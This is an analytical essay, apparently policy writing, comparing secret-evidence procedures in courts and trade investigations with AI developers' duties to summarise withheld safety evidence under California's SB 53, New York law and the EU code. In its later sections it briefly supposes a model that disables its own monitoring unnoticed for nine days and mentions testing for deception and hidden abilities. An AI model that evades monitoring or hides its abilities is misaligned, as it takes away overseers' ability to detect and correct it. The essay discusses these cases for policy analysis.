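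In old cases, Leveson also let officials put together evidence to support the report afterwards, as long as the evidence had existed at the time of the decision. He acknowledged the criticism that this justifies decisions retrospectively, but answered that a successful challenge would only lead to a fresh decision, in which the government could use the same evidence. Even if he is right, the advocate may be testing a better case than the one that persuaded the minister.

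Outside reviewers of AI safety evidence face a similar problem if they see only a developer's own account of its tests.

### The advocates' complaints and the Ouseley review

When ministers proposed extending closed hearings in 2011, they said the existing ones had proved capable of being fair. A special advocate writing in UK Human Rights Blog's *Should more trials be held in secret?* (2011) called this "highly debatable". While Parliament debated the bill, the government promised special advocates more training, better support, a review of the limits on communication and a database of closed judgments.

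Ten years later, 33 special advocates made a joint submission to Sir Duncan Ouseley's review of the 2013 Act. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) points out that between them they had worked on every case in which a court had used the Act. They distinguished the unfairness inherent in closed hearings from the unfairness the government could avoid, and complained that the government had broken its promises and made the hearings less fair than they had to be. They had an interest in better support for their own work, but apart from judges, nobody else outside government had seen these hearings firsthand.

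The Ministry of Justice review covered cases that began between June 2013 and June 2018. Ouseley, a retired judge with long experience of closed hearings who had sat with Leveson in 2015, concluded that the Act was achieving its aims and that the practical problems its critics had predicted had mostly not occurred. But his terms of reference excluded the question of whether closed hearings should exist. An advocate's inability to ask about an alibi is part of the design of these hearings, so his favourable verdict does not settle whether an advocate can make up for a thin summary.

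Ouseley made 20 recommendations, and the government responded to them in the UK Government's *Closed material procedure* (2024). Several were about how advocates work:

| Recommendation | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Write into court rules that government lawyers can approve an advocate's message without going to the court | Accepted |
| Recognise a confidential channel between the advocate and the excluded person's side | Accepted |
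| Let advocates file their own written grounds in the closed part of the case | Accepted |
| Create a secure database summarising the legal points in closed judgments | Accepted, but the work would take time |
| Decide urgently what support advocates need, and pay for it | Broadly accepted, with plans for an office in Northern Ireland and more training |
| Let advocates attend settlement talks and privately explain their arguments to the government | Rejected |
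| In Northern Ireland, give advocates closed witness statements well before the hearing | Rejected |

The first two changes mostly write existing practice into the rules, so they do little to relax the bar on communication. The database could make more difference, because both sides currently have to remember which secret rulings might be relevant, and the government's lawyers, who appear in case after case, probably remember more of them.

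Ouseley wanted witness statements provided early, because an advocate cannot easily press for more disclosure at the last minute and then ask the excluded person about whatever is disclosed. The government rejected this, saying that it would change the whole of civil litigation in Northern Ireland and that closed witnesses were too rare to justify it. It also kept advocates out of settlement talks, on the grounds that the talks deal only with open matters and that an advocate might accidentally reveal secret material. A claimant who receives an offer must therefore respond without advice from anyone on their side who knows how strong the secret case is.

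The government's delays angered the special advocates. Parliament had required the review as soon as reasonably practicable after June 2018, but the government did not commission it until February 2021. It then took almost a year to publish the finished report and another eighteen months to respond. In April 2024, shortly before the response came out, 25 advocates told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments. According to *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024), they made up most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. In *Washed-up* (McCullough, 2024), one of the leading advocates described the government's response as underwhelming.

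Closed hearings continued nonetheless. The UK Government's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) records 13 applications to use the procedure under the 2013 Act in the year to 24 June 2025. Courts granted permission 16 times that year, in some cases for earlier applications, and gave five closed judgments that made the final decision in a case. Two people who sued the Northern Ireland police for wrongful arrest lost in 2025, more than nine years after the police applied for a closed procedure.

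This report uses the fuller format that Ouseley recommended and lists the subject, dates and outcome of each case. But it does not record how much the excluded people learned or how often their advocates won more disclosure. That information would be the most useful evidence on whether advocates make a difference. Without it, outsiders have to rely on individual cases that become public.

### An advocate who lost her files

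The case of Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, is the most revealing of these because it shows both how much an advocate can achieve and how easily the government can hinder the advocate's work. Al-Libi is suing the British government. He alleges that its intelligence agencies sent questions for interrogators to ask him in secret CIA prisons, although they knew or should have known that the interrogators were torturing him.

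Al-Libi chose Rachel Toney as one of his two special advocates. She had acted in a similar claim by Abu Zubaydah, who was also held in the CIA's prisons, and still had the closed files from that case in her safe. Al-Libi's own lawyers argued that the government was not searching widely enough for relevant documents. Toney could compare its plans with what it had disclosed to her in the earlier case. In December 2025 the judge ruled in her favour on how much the government must disclose.

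The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), Britain's foreign intelligence agency, then pressed Toney to return the files. She had twice asked officials to collect them the previous year, but now wanted to keep them until a hearing in February and said she might ask the judge for permission. Lawyers at SIS and MI5, the domestic agency, discussed reporting her to her vetting officer, her professional regulator or the Attorney General.

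On 20 January 2026 a government security officer emailed Toney to say that staff would collect the files that day. She replied that she was away and did not agree to her notes being removed, but the officer had already set out and did not see her message. Three officials opened her safe, took the files and deleted the Zubaydah folder from her secure laptop. One of the officials was on the legal team defending the government against al-Libi's claim.

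Chamberlain found that the officials had not acted unlawfully, because staff at Toney's chambers had let them in. The officials had sealed the files in tamper-proof bags, and no lawyer for the other side had read them. He declined to find that SIS had an improper purpose, but he concluded that its sudden urgency came directly from Toney's use of the files, and that nobody had ever had any basis for suggesting she behaved improperly. The head of the Government Legal Department called the episode a "collective failure" and apologised. The files went back to Toney in February under a court order. In June Chamberlain postponed his final decision until the government had drawn up new rules for collecting such material.

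In Tariq's case in 2011, Lord Mance said that any breakdown in the separation between the support office and the government's other lawyers would come to light at once. When the separation did break down, this came to light at once, but the files had already gone. Toney was effective without any help from her client, but she relied on a safe and a laptop that her opponents' department could access, and she was lucky to have worked on the earlier case. Chamberlain held that in future, advocates will need permission from the court or the government to use closed documents from one case in another.

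### Canada and American cleared counsel

Canada added special advocates to its security deportation cases in 2008, after *Charkaoui*. As in Britain, the advocate can speak freely to the person facing deportation until the advocate receives the secret material, and then needs a judge's permission. But when the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the system in *Harkat*, it told judges to grant permission generously. A judge should refuse only if the government shows a real, rather than speculative, risk that the conversation would reveal something harmful.

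This could help the man with the stolen passport. After reading the border record, his advocate could ask to question him about all his documents over several years, including his driving licence and bank cards. He would not learn which document mattered, and if he mentioned the theft, the advocate could ask the government to check with the police. However, a guilty man might guess the reason for the questions, and the method works only for subjects that the advocate can hide among harmless ones.

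American courts have sometimes gone further and let the person's own lawyer read the secret evidence. This lawyer, known as cleared counsel, must have a security clearance and must not share the evidence with the client. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that prisoners at Guantanamo could challenge their detention, federal judges in Washington used this arrangement widely. The lawyers read the evidence in a secure facility and could still visit their clients afterwards.

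In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. US Department of the Treasury* (2011), a federal appeals court applied the same idea to financial sanctions. The Treasury had frozen the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon and listed it as a supporter of terrorism, relying partly on classified evidence. The court held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a cleared lawyer read the evidence. It accepted that the government might sometimes have good reason to keep evidence even from a cleared lawyer. But after reading the classified file, the judges decided that neither measure would have changed the result, so the charity lost on this point. To decide this, they had to guess what the lawyer or the charity would have said, which Lord Justice Sedley warned against.

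In July 2026 the US Justice Department made the first application to the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, which Congress had created thirty years earlier to deport foreigners on secret evidence. CBS News' *DOJ tests limits of secretive, never-before-used court to deport suspected terrorist* reports that permanent residents can have a lawyer with a security clearance, but the residents cannot see the classified evidence. Vladeck, a law professor, notes in his newsletter post *239. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* that the cleared lawyer is available in only some of the court's cases.

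Cleared counsel has an advantage over the British system because one lawyer knows both the secret evidence and the client's story, and can ask follow-up questions. But the lawyer must hide things from the client at every meeting, and a sudden interest in one particular week may reveal what is in the file. The client may also stop trusting a lawyer who cannot explain an obviously important piece of advice. A special advocate who never speaks to the person after seeing the secret evidence avoids these problems, but cannot ask the person follow-up questions.

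### What an advocate can do alone

An advocate can do some of the work with little help from the client. To argue that a document is not really secret, the advocate mainly needs to know what is already public and why officials object to disclosing it. Special advocates did this successfully in one of the family cases. An advocate who has the underlying evidence can also check whether a report matches its sources, whether dates conflict and whether officials followed their own rules.

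Legal arguments may need even less. Until July 2025, the British government kept secret a data leak that had put Afghans at risk. Doughty Street Chambers' *Secret court appeal judgment addressing Afghan data leak opened* describes how special advocates challenged the policy for relocating those affected, arguing that it was irrational and too rigid. Neither the people bringing the appeals nor their own lawyers knew about the hearing. The appellants might have known things about life in hiding that bore on whether the policy was rational, but the advocates could make the main legal points without them.

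The advocate is much weaker when the case depends on what the person did, as it did for MB. Without the person's answers, the advocate can only suggest possibilities, some of which may be wrong. An advocate might argue that the man accused of attending the camp went to the town for innocent reasons, when he never left home.

A specific allegation does much to solve this problem, because the man can give his own lawyers an alibi, which they can send to the advocate for cross-examining the government's witnesses. For evidence he could not guess at, such as the use of his passport, he would need either a fuller gist or an advocate permitted to ask him about it.

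Under its sliding scale, the European Court of Human Rights expects stronger safeguards when a person learns less, and it often counts a special advocate as one of them. This is a problem when the dispute is about the person's own conduct, because a thinner summary leaves the person with less to tell the advocate, which makes the advocate less effective. A court can reasonably rely on an advocate to examine officials' motives, as in Tariq's case, but a suspect like MB needs a gist before an advocate can do much for him.

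## Whether a summary can convey the substance without giving away the secret

Governments often reply that they cannot safely give a suspect like MB the gist he needs, because any summary detailed enough to help him would also help a terrorist work out where the information came from. Judges find this claim hard to test, since the danger depends less on a summary's wording than on what its readers already know.

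### How a harmless-looking summary reveals a source

Suppose forty men belong to a paramilitary group, and one of them informs for the police. A gist released at an inquest shows that the police knew the target of an attack in advance. The group's leaders had told twelve members the target. Years later, a gist in another case shows that the police knew where the group hid its guns. Nine members knew the hiding place. Neither gist names anyone, and most readers would learn little from either. But if only two men knew both the target and the hiding place, the leaders now have two suspects. To see the danger, the official who approved the second gist would have had to remember the first one and know who in the group knew what.

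In August 2026 the High Court refused to let a former senior officer or his lawyers see secret evidence given to a British public inquiry on Afghanistan (Farbey, 2026, *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan*). Farbey feared that somebody might accidentally leak "apparently innocuous detail" that others could piece together, and that even a lawyer's body language or silence in answer to a client's question might reveal something. She thought the risk was greater because the officer's old job would help him fill in the gaps. Anyone can read a public gist, so officials have to consider what the best-informed reader could work out from it.

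Even the fact that a hearing took place can help reveal who a witness is. Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who chairs the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, explained how in his March 2026 *Ruling on the approach in principle to Restricted closed hearings*. Someone determined to identify an anonymous witness might notice that a colleague was suddenly absent from work, or see him near the building where the inquiry sat. Haddon-Cave therefore held that he might sometimes refuse to say whether a secret hearing had happened.

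Lawyers call such a refusal "neither confirm nor deny", or NCND, and British governments follow this policy on informers. Suppose the police files on a killing show that no informer was involved. A gist revealing this might endanger nobody connected with the killing. But if officials released such a gist whenever no informer was involved, people would soon infer that a refusal meant there was one. NCND can therefore block a gist that is harmless in itself to protect people in other cases, and a judge who reads only the gist and the file will not see that harm.

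### The two gists in the Thompson inquest

The leading British decision on whether a gist is safe arose from the inquest into the death of Liam Paul Thompson, whom loyalist gunmen shot in a taxi in Belfast in 1994. The inquest opened in 1995, but the coroner, Louisa Fee, did not begin hearing evidence until April 2023. Her questions included whether anyone in the security forces had passed information to the killers, and whether the authorities had known of a possible attack on the taxi firm. Thompson's family suspected collusion. They say that days before the shooting, police found a map of the firm's depot in a Royal Marine's locker and arrested him for supplying information to the group that later claimed responsibility.

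Under a law passed in 2023, Fee, the coroner, had to hear all the evidence before 1 May 2024 or give up the inquest. The police had shown her seven folders of secret documents, and at their request Steve Baker, a Northern Ireland minister, claimed public interest immunity for all seven. Coroners cannot hold closed hearings, so she would have to leave out whatever she accepted as immune. On 4 March 2024 she accepted the claim for every folder, but thought she could release a gist of some information in the seventh.

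*In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State* (Lords Sales and Stephens, 2025) describes how the police soon changed their position. On 7 March a barrister for the police told Fee that the seventh folder was not suitable for a gist, but in a letter of the same date the Chief Constable objected only to her wording. When she decided to release her version anyway, he and the Northern Ireland Secretary each went to court to stop her. The Chief Constable argued that this first gist would break the NCND policy and damage national security.

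On 21 March he proposed a second gist, which he considered safe because it was "general and not specific". Four days later a High Court judge upheld the first one, and the Chief Constable accepted that decision too. Fee nevertheless adopted the second gist in April. The Northern Ireland Secretary continued to oppose both gists, and neither is public.

The High Court judge, Mr Justice Humphreys, also upheld the second gist. In both rulings he asked whether Fee had acted lawfully, fairly and within the range of decisions open to a reasonable coroner, not whether he himself would have made the same decision. On 30 April the Court of Appeal in Belfast agreed with him by two votes to one. Lady Chief Justice Keegan thought the disclosure would reassure Thompson's family and maintain public confidence in the investigation.

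The same day, Fee ended the inquest. She had run out of time, and she had also concluded that the withheld information was of "central importance" and that she could not have investigated the death properly without it. She called for a public inquiry, which could consider the documents in closed hearings. The dispute over the gists continued after the inquest ended, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously blocked both.

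### Who assesses the danger and who strikes the balance

The Supreme Court divided the decision into two parts. The minister assesses how much harm disclosure would do, and a court must accept that assessment unless it is irrational, has no evidence to support it or ignores something relevant. The court then weighs the harm against the reasons for disclosure and makes the final decision. If somebody challenges the result, the reviewing court must redo the weighing itself. Humphreys and the Court of Appeal had therefore asked the wrong question.

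Fee had made a different mistake. She gave the minister's assessment "proper regard" but decided that her gists removed any real risk of serious harm. The Supreme Court held that she could not reach that conclusion without first finding his assessment irrational or unsupported. She had also decided to release both gists without asking the Northern Ireland Secretary for his views on either. This was a serious omission, because the minister's certificates covered the documents, and whether a short summary of them would be dangerous to release was a separate question.

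The court preferred a minister's view to that of the police, although the police held the documents and had experience of running informers. The judges pointed out that the Chief Constable had not consulted the other agencies with an interest in the matter. An informer working for Britain in a dangerous foreign country might hear about a disclosure in Belfast and wonder whether his own secret was safe. The Northern Ireland Secretary could collect the views of all the agencies, and had the political responsibility for judging what national security required.

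These are good reasons to ask the minister but weaker reasons to treat his answer as almost conclusive. The government's evidence about the second gist included a sworn statement from a Security Service officer who had read the gist but not the folder it summarised. He gave three reasons for thinking the gist dangerous, all in what the judges called "theoretical and general terms". The Northern Ireland Secretary accepted that the officer should have provided more detail. The judges warned that such evidence could become "purely formulaic". But their test gives ministers only a limited reason to improve it, because a court can reject an assessment for lack of evidence only if there is none.

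The judges found almost no benefit to weigh against the harm. Both gists were very short and abstract, and the judges did not think Fee could have used either to make findings about how Thompson died. By the time she chose the second one, she could no longer finish the inquest before the deadline. Nobody would have tested the information in it, and the judges thought this would encourage rumours. They accepted that a gist might sometimes be worth releasing in an unfinished inquest, for example if it settled who the dead person was.

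They also saw a reason for extra caution at inquests. If a coroner orders the release of a gist, the government cannot protect the secret by withdrawing the evidence, as it can in a control order case or a prosecution, because the coroner is investigating a death rather than deciding a claim.

### The case against the ruling

In *Legacy Issues*, Deb, Murray and Tan object that the Supreme Court never explained how such an abstract summary could harm national security. Two of the three are on the board of the organisation that represented Thompson's brother, but their question is a fair one. Such a summary might do harm if, for example, only three people knew about an attack beforehand. The public would learn very little from a gist revealing that the police had "relevant information", but those three would learn that one of them had probably talked. The judges heard evidence in private and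 may have had a danger of this kind in mind, but they did not say so, and they decided that a closed judgment was unnecessary. Their published reasons explain why a court must normally accept the minister's assessment but do not show why the assessment was right.

Deb and colleagues also argue that the ruling turns a safeguard against ministers into one that protects them. A higher court can now reconsider the whole balance, but it must start from the minister's account of the harm, so in practice it will mainly correct judges who have not deferred enough. This argument goes a little too far, because a higher court could also order disclosure if a lower one had undervalued disclosure. But somebody who wants a gist can usually argue only about how useful it would be, without seeing the evidence.

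The ruling also makes it difficult to write an acceptable gist. A vague one is of little use, which counts against disclosure, while a more detailed one is more likely to look dangerous to the minister. A gist can avoid both problems if it gives a detail that matters to the case but does not point to the source. This is often possible when the question is what a suspect did, as with the dates of the training camp. In Thompson's case, Fee was investigating what the security forces had known, perhaps from an informer, and whether they had acted on it. The information the family wanted was therefore very close to what the government wanted to hide. The case is weak evidence that gists are unsafe in general, because it concerned a question that was unusually hard to summarise.

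Another killing in Northern Ireland shows that a detail can be informative without naming anyone, yet not be enough for an inquest to continue. Loyalists abducted and murdered Sean Brown, the chairman of a Gaelic sports club, in 1997. According to The Irish Times' *UK Supreme Court reserves judgment on public inquiry into murder of GAA* (2026), a court heard that intelligence linked at least 25 people to the murder. The number gives the public some idea of how much the authorities knew, but the coroner still stopped the inquest in March 2024 because he could not proceed without the withheld material. In October 2026, the Supreme Court heard the government's appeal against an order to hold a public inquiry and reserved its decision.

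Thompson's family may also have to rely on others to see the evidence for them. The Supreme Court suggested either a public inquiry with closed hearings or a review by the Independent Commission for Reconciliation and Information Recovery, which the 2023 law set up. Victims' families had challenged that law, but the Supreme Court ruled in May 2026 that they had not shown that the commission's investigations would breach human rights law (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach calls for ‘continued progress’ on NI legacy law after UK government*, 2026).

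Daniel Holder, who directs the organisation that represented Thompson's brother, told The Irish Times (*UK court rules against release of Troubles-era information in far-reaching judgment*, 2025) that the ruling could help a minister conceal the involvement of state agents in killings. The case of Stakeknife, a former army agent, shows why people worry about this. A police investigation linked him to at least 14 murders and concluded that his work had probably led to more deaths than it prevented. Most people believe he was Freddie Scappaticci, an IRA member who died in 2023, but the government has refused to confirm it.

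In February 2026 a committee of MPs concluded that naming Stakeknife would be strongly in the public interest. The Independent's *Westminster committee urges Government to formally name Stakeknife* reports that the committee had been assured that this would neither endanger active agents nor deter new ones. It had heard from the head of the investigation and his predecessor, Jon Boutcher, who both already favoured naming him. But Boutcher is also the Chief Constable who thought the second Thompson gist was safe, and he knows more than most people about how the state handles informers. The government said it could not yet respond, partly because it was still considering the Thompson judgment, according to The Independent's *Government’s continuing refusal to name Stakeknife ‘deeply insulting’ to victims*.

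### Moving evidence into the open in the Afghanistan case

The Afghanistan inquiry is investigating whether British forces killed people unlawfully during operations between 2010 and 2013. Some witnesses refused to give evidence if anyone from the military was present. In summer 2025, the inquiry's chair, Haddon-Cave, heard them in what the inquiry called Green hearings. He let in a small group of senior civilians and lawyers from the Ministry of Defence, but excluded a former senior officer, Witness IIA126, and his lawyers. The officer went to the High Court because he feared that the inquiry might criticise him based on evidence he had never heard.

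His challenge also involved secret material, so Farbey had to decide how much of it he could see before a separate hearing on the challenge itself. She applied different rules to two kinds of material. The Justice and Security Act 2013 requires a judge to withhold material if disclosing it would damage national security, however useful it would be to the excluded person. For other sensitive material, such as evidence that might endanger a witness, the judge weighs the harm against the benefits of openness.

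The inquiry's lawyers argued that she should largely follow Haddon-Cave's decisions about what to keep secret for this second kind of material. She refused, because she was responsible for the fairness of the case in her own court, but she would respect his judgment on matters he knew particularly well. She therefore had more freedom than Fee, who had been dealing with a minister's assessment of national security.

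Farbey checked that the inquiry had been candid with the court and that its reasons for secrecy were specific and convincing. After considering the special advocates' arguments, she decided for herself that nothing more could be disclosed through a gist, redaction or any other method. Her detailed reasons are in a closed judgment, so the public cannot tell whether she was right. But the special advocates for the families of Afghans who had been killed had already reached an agreement with the inquiry that led to the release of some closed material as gists. Special advocates may achieve more by negotiating over particular passages than by asking a judge to overrule officials at a hearing.

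The officer also complained that the gist of the Green hearings was much less detailed than the inquiry's gists of other closed hearings. Farbey replied that it was short but had "meaningful content". The inquiry has said publicly that the evidence concerns an occasion when somebody shot a sleeping person in the head during an operation to detain people. This describes a grave allegation clearly, but without a date or place an officer could do little more than deny knowing about it. If only a few soldiers were present, however, a date might be enough to identify the witness, so the inquiry may be least able to release the detail that would help the officer most.

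Haddon-Cave's ruling on secret hearings is more demanding than the Thompson judgment in one respect. He described "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) not as a legal principle but as a departure from normal procedure that needs justification. He adopted a test that the Afghan families had proposed for protecting a witness's anonymity. The chair must have evidence of a compelling public interest in withholding the information, be satisfied that nothing less would protect that interest, and keep the decision under review. Haddon-Cave could not foresee the inquiry having to refuse indefinitely to say whether a hearing had taken place, because the risk of someone connecting a hearing with a colleague's absence falls over time. The inquiry had already announced in August 2025 that the Green hearings were over.

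The government's argument in Thompson's case does not weaken with time in the same way. It depends partly on how informers elsewhere would react to a disclosure, and even one about a killing thirty years ago might alarm them. This makes the argument hard to disprove, which is a reason to require better evidence for it than an officer's general remarks.

### Public summaries of company secrets

An AI developer's secrets will often be more like a manufacturer's than a spy's. In anti-dumping investigations, trade officials have long required companies to summarise confidential business information for their competitors. These investigations begin when a country's producers complain that foreign companies are exporting goods at unfairly low prices, usually below what they charge at home. If officials find that this pricing has harmed the domestic industry, the government can impose extra duties.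 To investigate, officials need figures on sales, prices and costs that companies don't want their rivals to see.

The World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement lets companies keep information confidential if they show good cause. But under Article 6.5.1, the authorities must require them to provide public summaries "in sufficient detail to permit a reasonable understanding of the substance" of the information. In exceptional circumstances, a company may say that the information cannot be summarised, but it must explain why. If the authorities decide that a claim to confidentiality is unjustified and the company will not release the information even in summary, they may disregard the information.

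In *EC – Fasteners*, China challenged duties that the European Union had imposed in 2009 on Chinese screws, bolts and similar products. It complained to the World Trade Organization partly because officials had not made European producers properly summarise their confidential evidence. In 2011 the organisation's Appellate Body upheld this complaint about two Italian companies, Agrati and Fontana Luigi. It held that a summary must allow the other parties to respond and defend their interests, and that officials must examine a company's reasons for saying that a summary is impossible rather than simply accept them.

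This is almost the reverse of the approach in Thompson's case, where the court had to accept the minister's view of the danger unless it was irrational or unsupported. Part of the difference is justified. If trade officials demand too much detail, a company may lose business, whereas a mistake about an informer may get someone killed. Officials can also compare one company's summary with those of its competitors, which makes an exaggerated claim of secrecy easier to spot. A company withholding information for commercial reasons also has a weaker claim to be believed without question than a minister protecting an informer.

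American rules are more specific about numbers. Under the US Commerce Department's regulations, a company can generally summarise its figures adequately by grouping them, converting them into an index or replacing them with figures within 10 per cent of the real ones. If a set of figures is very large, the company must summarise a representative sample of at least 1 per cent. Lawyers for the other side can usually see the full figures under a protective order, which forbids them to show their clients. The public summary is therefore mainly for the clients, who know the industry and may notice things that their lawyers miss.

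### Turning a sales table into an index

Suppose a company that makes steel bolts complains about cheap imports. To create an index, it expresses each figure as a percentage of the 2022 figure, so the index for 2022 is always 100. It sold 8,000 tonnes in 2022 and 6,000 in 2024, so its sales index for 2024 is 6,000 ÷ 8,000 × 100 = 75. These figures are invented.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
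| **Confidential figures** | | | |
| Tonnes sold | 8,000 | 7,200 | 6,000 |
| Price per tonne | €1,500 | €1,450 | €1,350 |
| Cost per tonne | €1,350 | €1,400 | €1,420 |
| **Public index** | | | |
| Sales | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Price | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Cost | 100 | 104 | 105 |

An importer who sees only the index can still respond usefully, for example by showing that demand for bolts fell by a quarter over the same period, so imports were not to blame for the lost sales. But the index does not show that the company went from a profit of €150 a tonne to a loss of €70. A reader can tell that its margins shrank but not whether it still made money, which matters to a claim that imports have harmed it. The company could fill this gap by adding that it made a loss in 2024, without giving the amount.

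Figures within 10 per cent of the real ones, by contrast, show roughly how big the company is but can misstate the trend. The company could publish sales of 7,300 tonnes for 2022, 7,800 for 2023 and 6,500 for 2024. Sales would then appear to rise in 2023, when they really fell by a tenth.

Publishing both versions would correct the trend, but it would also give away much of the secret. The published figure of 7,300 tonnes for 2022 means real sales were at most about 8,100 tonnes, and the figure of 7,800 for 2023 means real sales were at least about 7,090. The index shows that sales in 2023 were 90 per cent of those in 2022, so sales in 2022 were at least about 7,900 tonnes. A competitor could then work out that the company sold between about 7,900 and 8,100 tonnes in 2022, although each summary on its own would hide the number fairly well.

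Outside information can expose even more. If a manager told a trade magazine that the company sold 8,000 tonnes in 2022, readers can use the index to work out its sales in every other year. If the country has only two bolt makers and officials publish their combined sales, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. A company can check for most of these problems before it publishes, because it knows its own figures and much of what its competitors know. An official writing a gist about an informer rarely knows as much about the people who might be looking for the informer.

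## What AI developers must publish about safety evidence they withhold

If a bolt maker has no good reason to keep its figures secret and still refuses to summarise them, trade officials can disregard the figures. AI developers face no comparable threat. The laws and company policies on their safety reports mostly require them to show where something is missing and let them decide how much to say about it.

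### How test results lead to a release

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users or evades monitoring. Staff then judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. At Anthropic, experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may release. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust need to approve it only if Anthropic is relying heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger posed by competitors' models.

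A rating such as "low" rests on a series of claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document with the missing incident, makes eight claims about misalignment. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Another is that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about. The missing incident might support the claim about safeguards if staff caught it within minutes, but would weaken that claim if nobody noticed for a month.

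Developers withhold some material, such as instructions for growing a pathogen or a working attack on a computer system, because it is dangerous. They keep test questions secret because later models may learn the answers during training. Partners may have supplied data under contract, and governments may classify the results of tests they helped to run. In most of these cases the developer can still describe the test and report roughly how the model did.

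Training methods are harder to summarise because sometimes the method is the evidence. One claim in the August report is that Anthropic's training processes probably did not produce severe misalignment without anyone noticing. An outsider can hardly assess this without knowing what those processes were.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this kind of secrecy in November 2026, after the company redacted much of an outside report on how quickly its research was speeding up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive. He also feared that publishing them would help other developers speed up, increasing the risks. He accepted that the redactions made the report harder to check. Both reasons may be sincere, but they justify the same redactions,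 so outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy protects the public rather than the company.

### California's duty to describe the gap

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that achieves the same abilities with less computing power falls outside it. The heaviest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. By the time they release a new model, they must publish summaries of four things:

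1. their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
2. the results of those assessments
3. how far outside evaluators were involved
4. the other steps they took under their own published safety framework.

A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

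SB 53 does not say how informative a summary must be. It has no equivalent of the tests that trade officials and American criminal courts apply to summaries, and a developer might comply by stating that it tested the model for biological risk and found the risk acceptable.

It allows a developer to make only those redactions that are necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years and, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version. It can leave out a description that would itself reveal the secret, much as the British government refuses to say whether anyone was an informer.

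Suppose a model switched off the program that was monitoring it, and staff took nine days to notice. The developer could write that it had removed "an account of one incident, to protect our cybersecurity". This describes what is missing and gives a reason, so it would probably satisfy the Act. Readers would learn far more if the developer added that the model had interfered with its own monitoring, and this would help few attackers. A court might decide that the "character" of a redaction includes how the missing material bears on the risk assessment, but the Act's wording does not clearly require this.

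The developer first decides what to redact, and it need not send the unredacted version to anyone. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company in the top category. The Attorney General may be unable to tell that a redaction hides something important unless an employee says so. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities. The five-year rule should ensure that the evidence still exists when investigators ask for it.

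A separate rule may be more useful against a misleading redaction. The California Legislature also banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including statements outside the documents that the Act requires. A developer that removed its best evidence of a high risk and then called the risk low could therefore be in breach. It would have a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The defence would presumably protect a company that honestly misjudged a risk and later corrected its rating, as Anthropic did with its February report.

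State officials receive some safety information that the public does not. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The model that switched off its monitoring would count as a critical safety incident if it had deceived the developer outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report that combines and anonymises them, so the nine days might appear only as part of a total.

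### New York, the European Union and Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. The main differences are in enforcement. Under New York's law, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A specialised office may question redactions more often than an attorney general with many other duties. But New York's law also sets no test for how much information a summary must give readers.

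The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report on each new model by the time the model reaches the market. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It may redact the report only where national security law requires.

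The public receives less, because signatories publish only a summarised version, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summary must include a high-level description of the results and the safeguards. A developer does not have to publish a summary for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed under the code.

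Unlike California, the EU ties the summary to a purpose, which is to reduce risk. A summary could do that without letting readers check the developer's conclusion. For example, a warning to hospitals about a particular misuse need not explain how the developer rated the danger. The developer first decides what is necessary, and the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report. Breaking a promise in the code is not itself an offence, but it makes compliance with the Act harder to prove. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

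This is close to Lord Hoffmann's position in MB's case, with the AI Office as the independent judge who reads the whole file. But developers do not need the office's approval to release a model, and no special advocate argues the other side.

The US Congress has not yet passed a law of this kind. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each of the three main proposals in early December would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Those powers would mainly inform officials. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so California's duty to describe redactions would remain in force.

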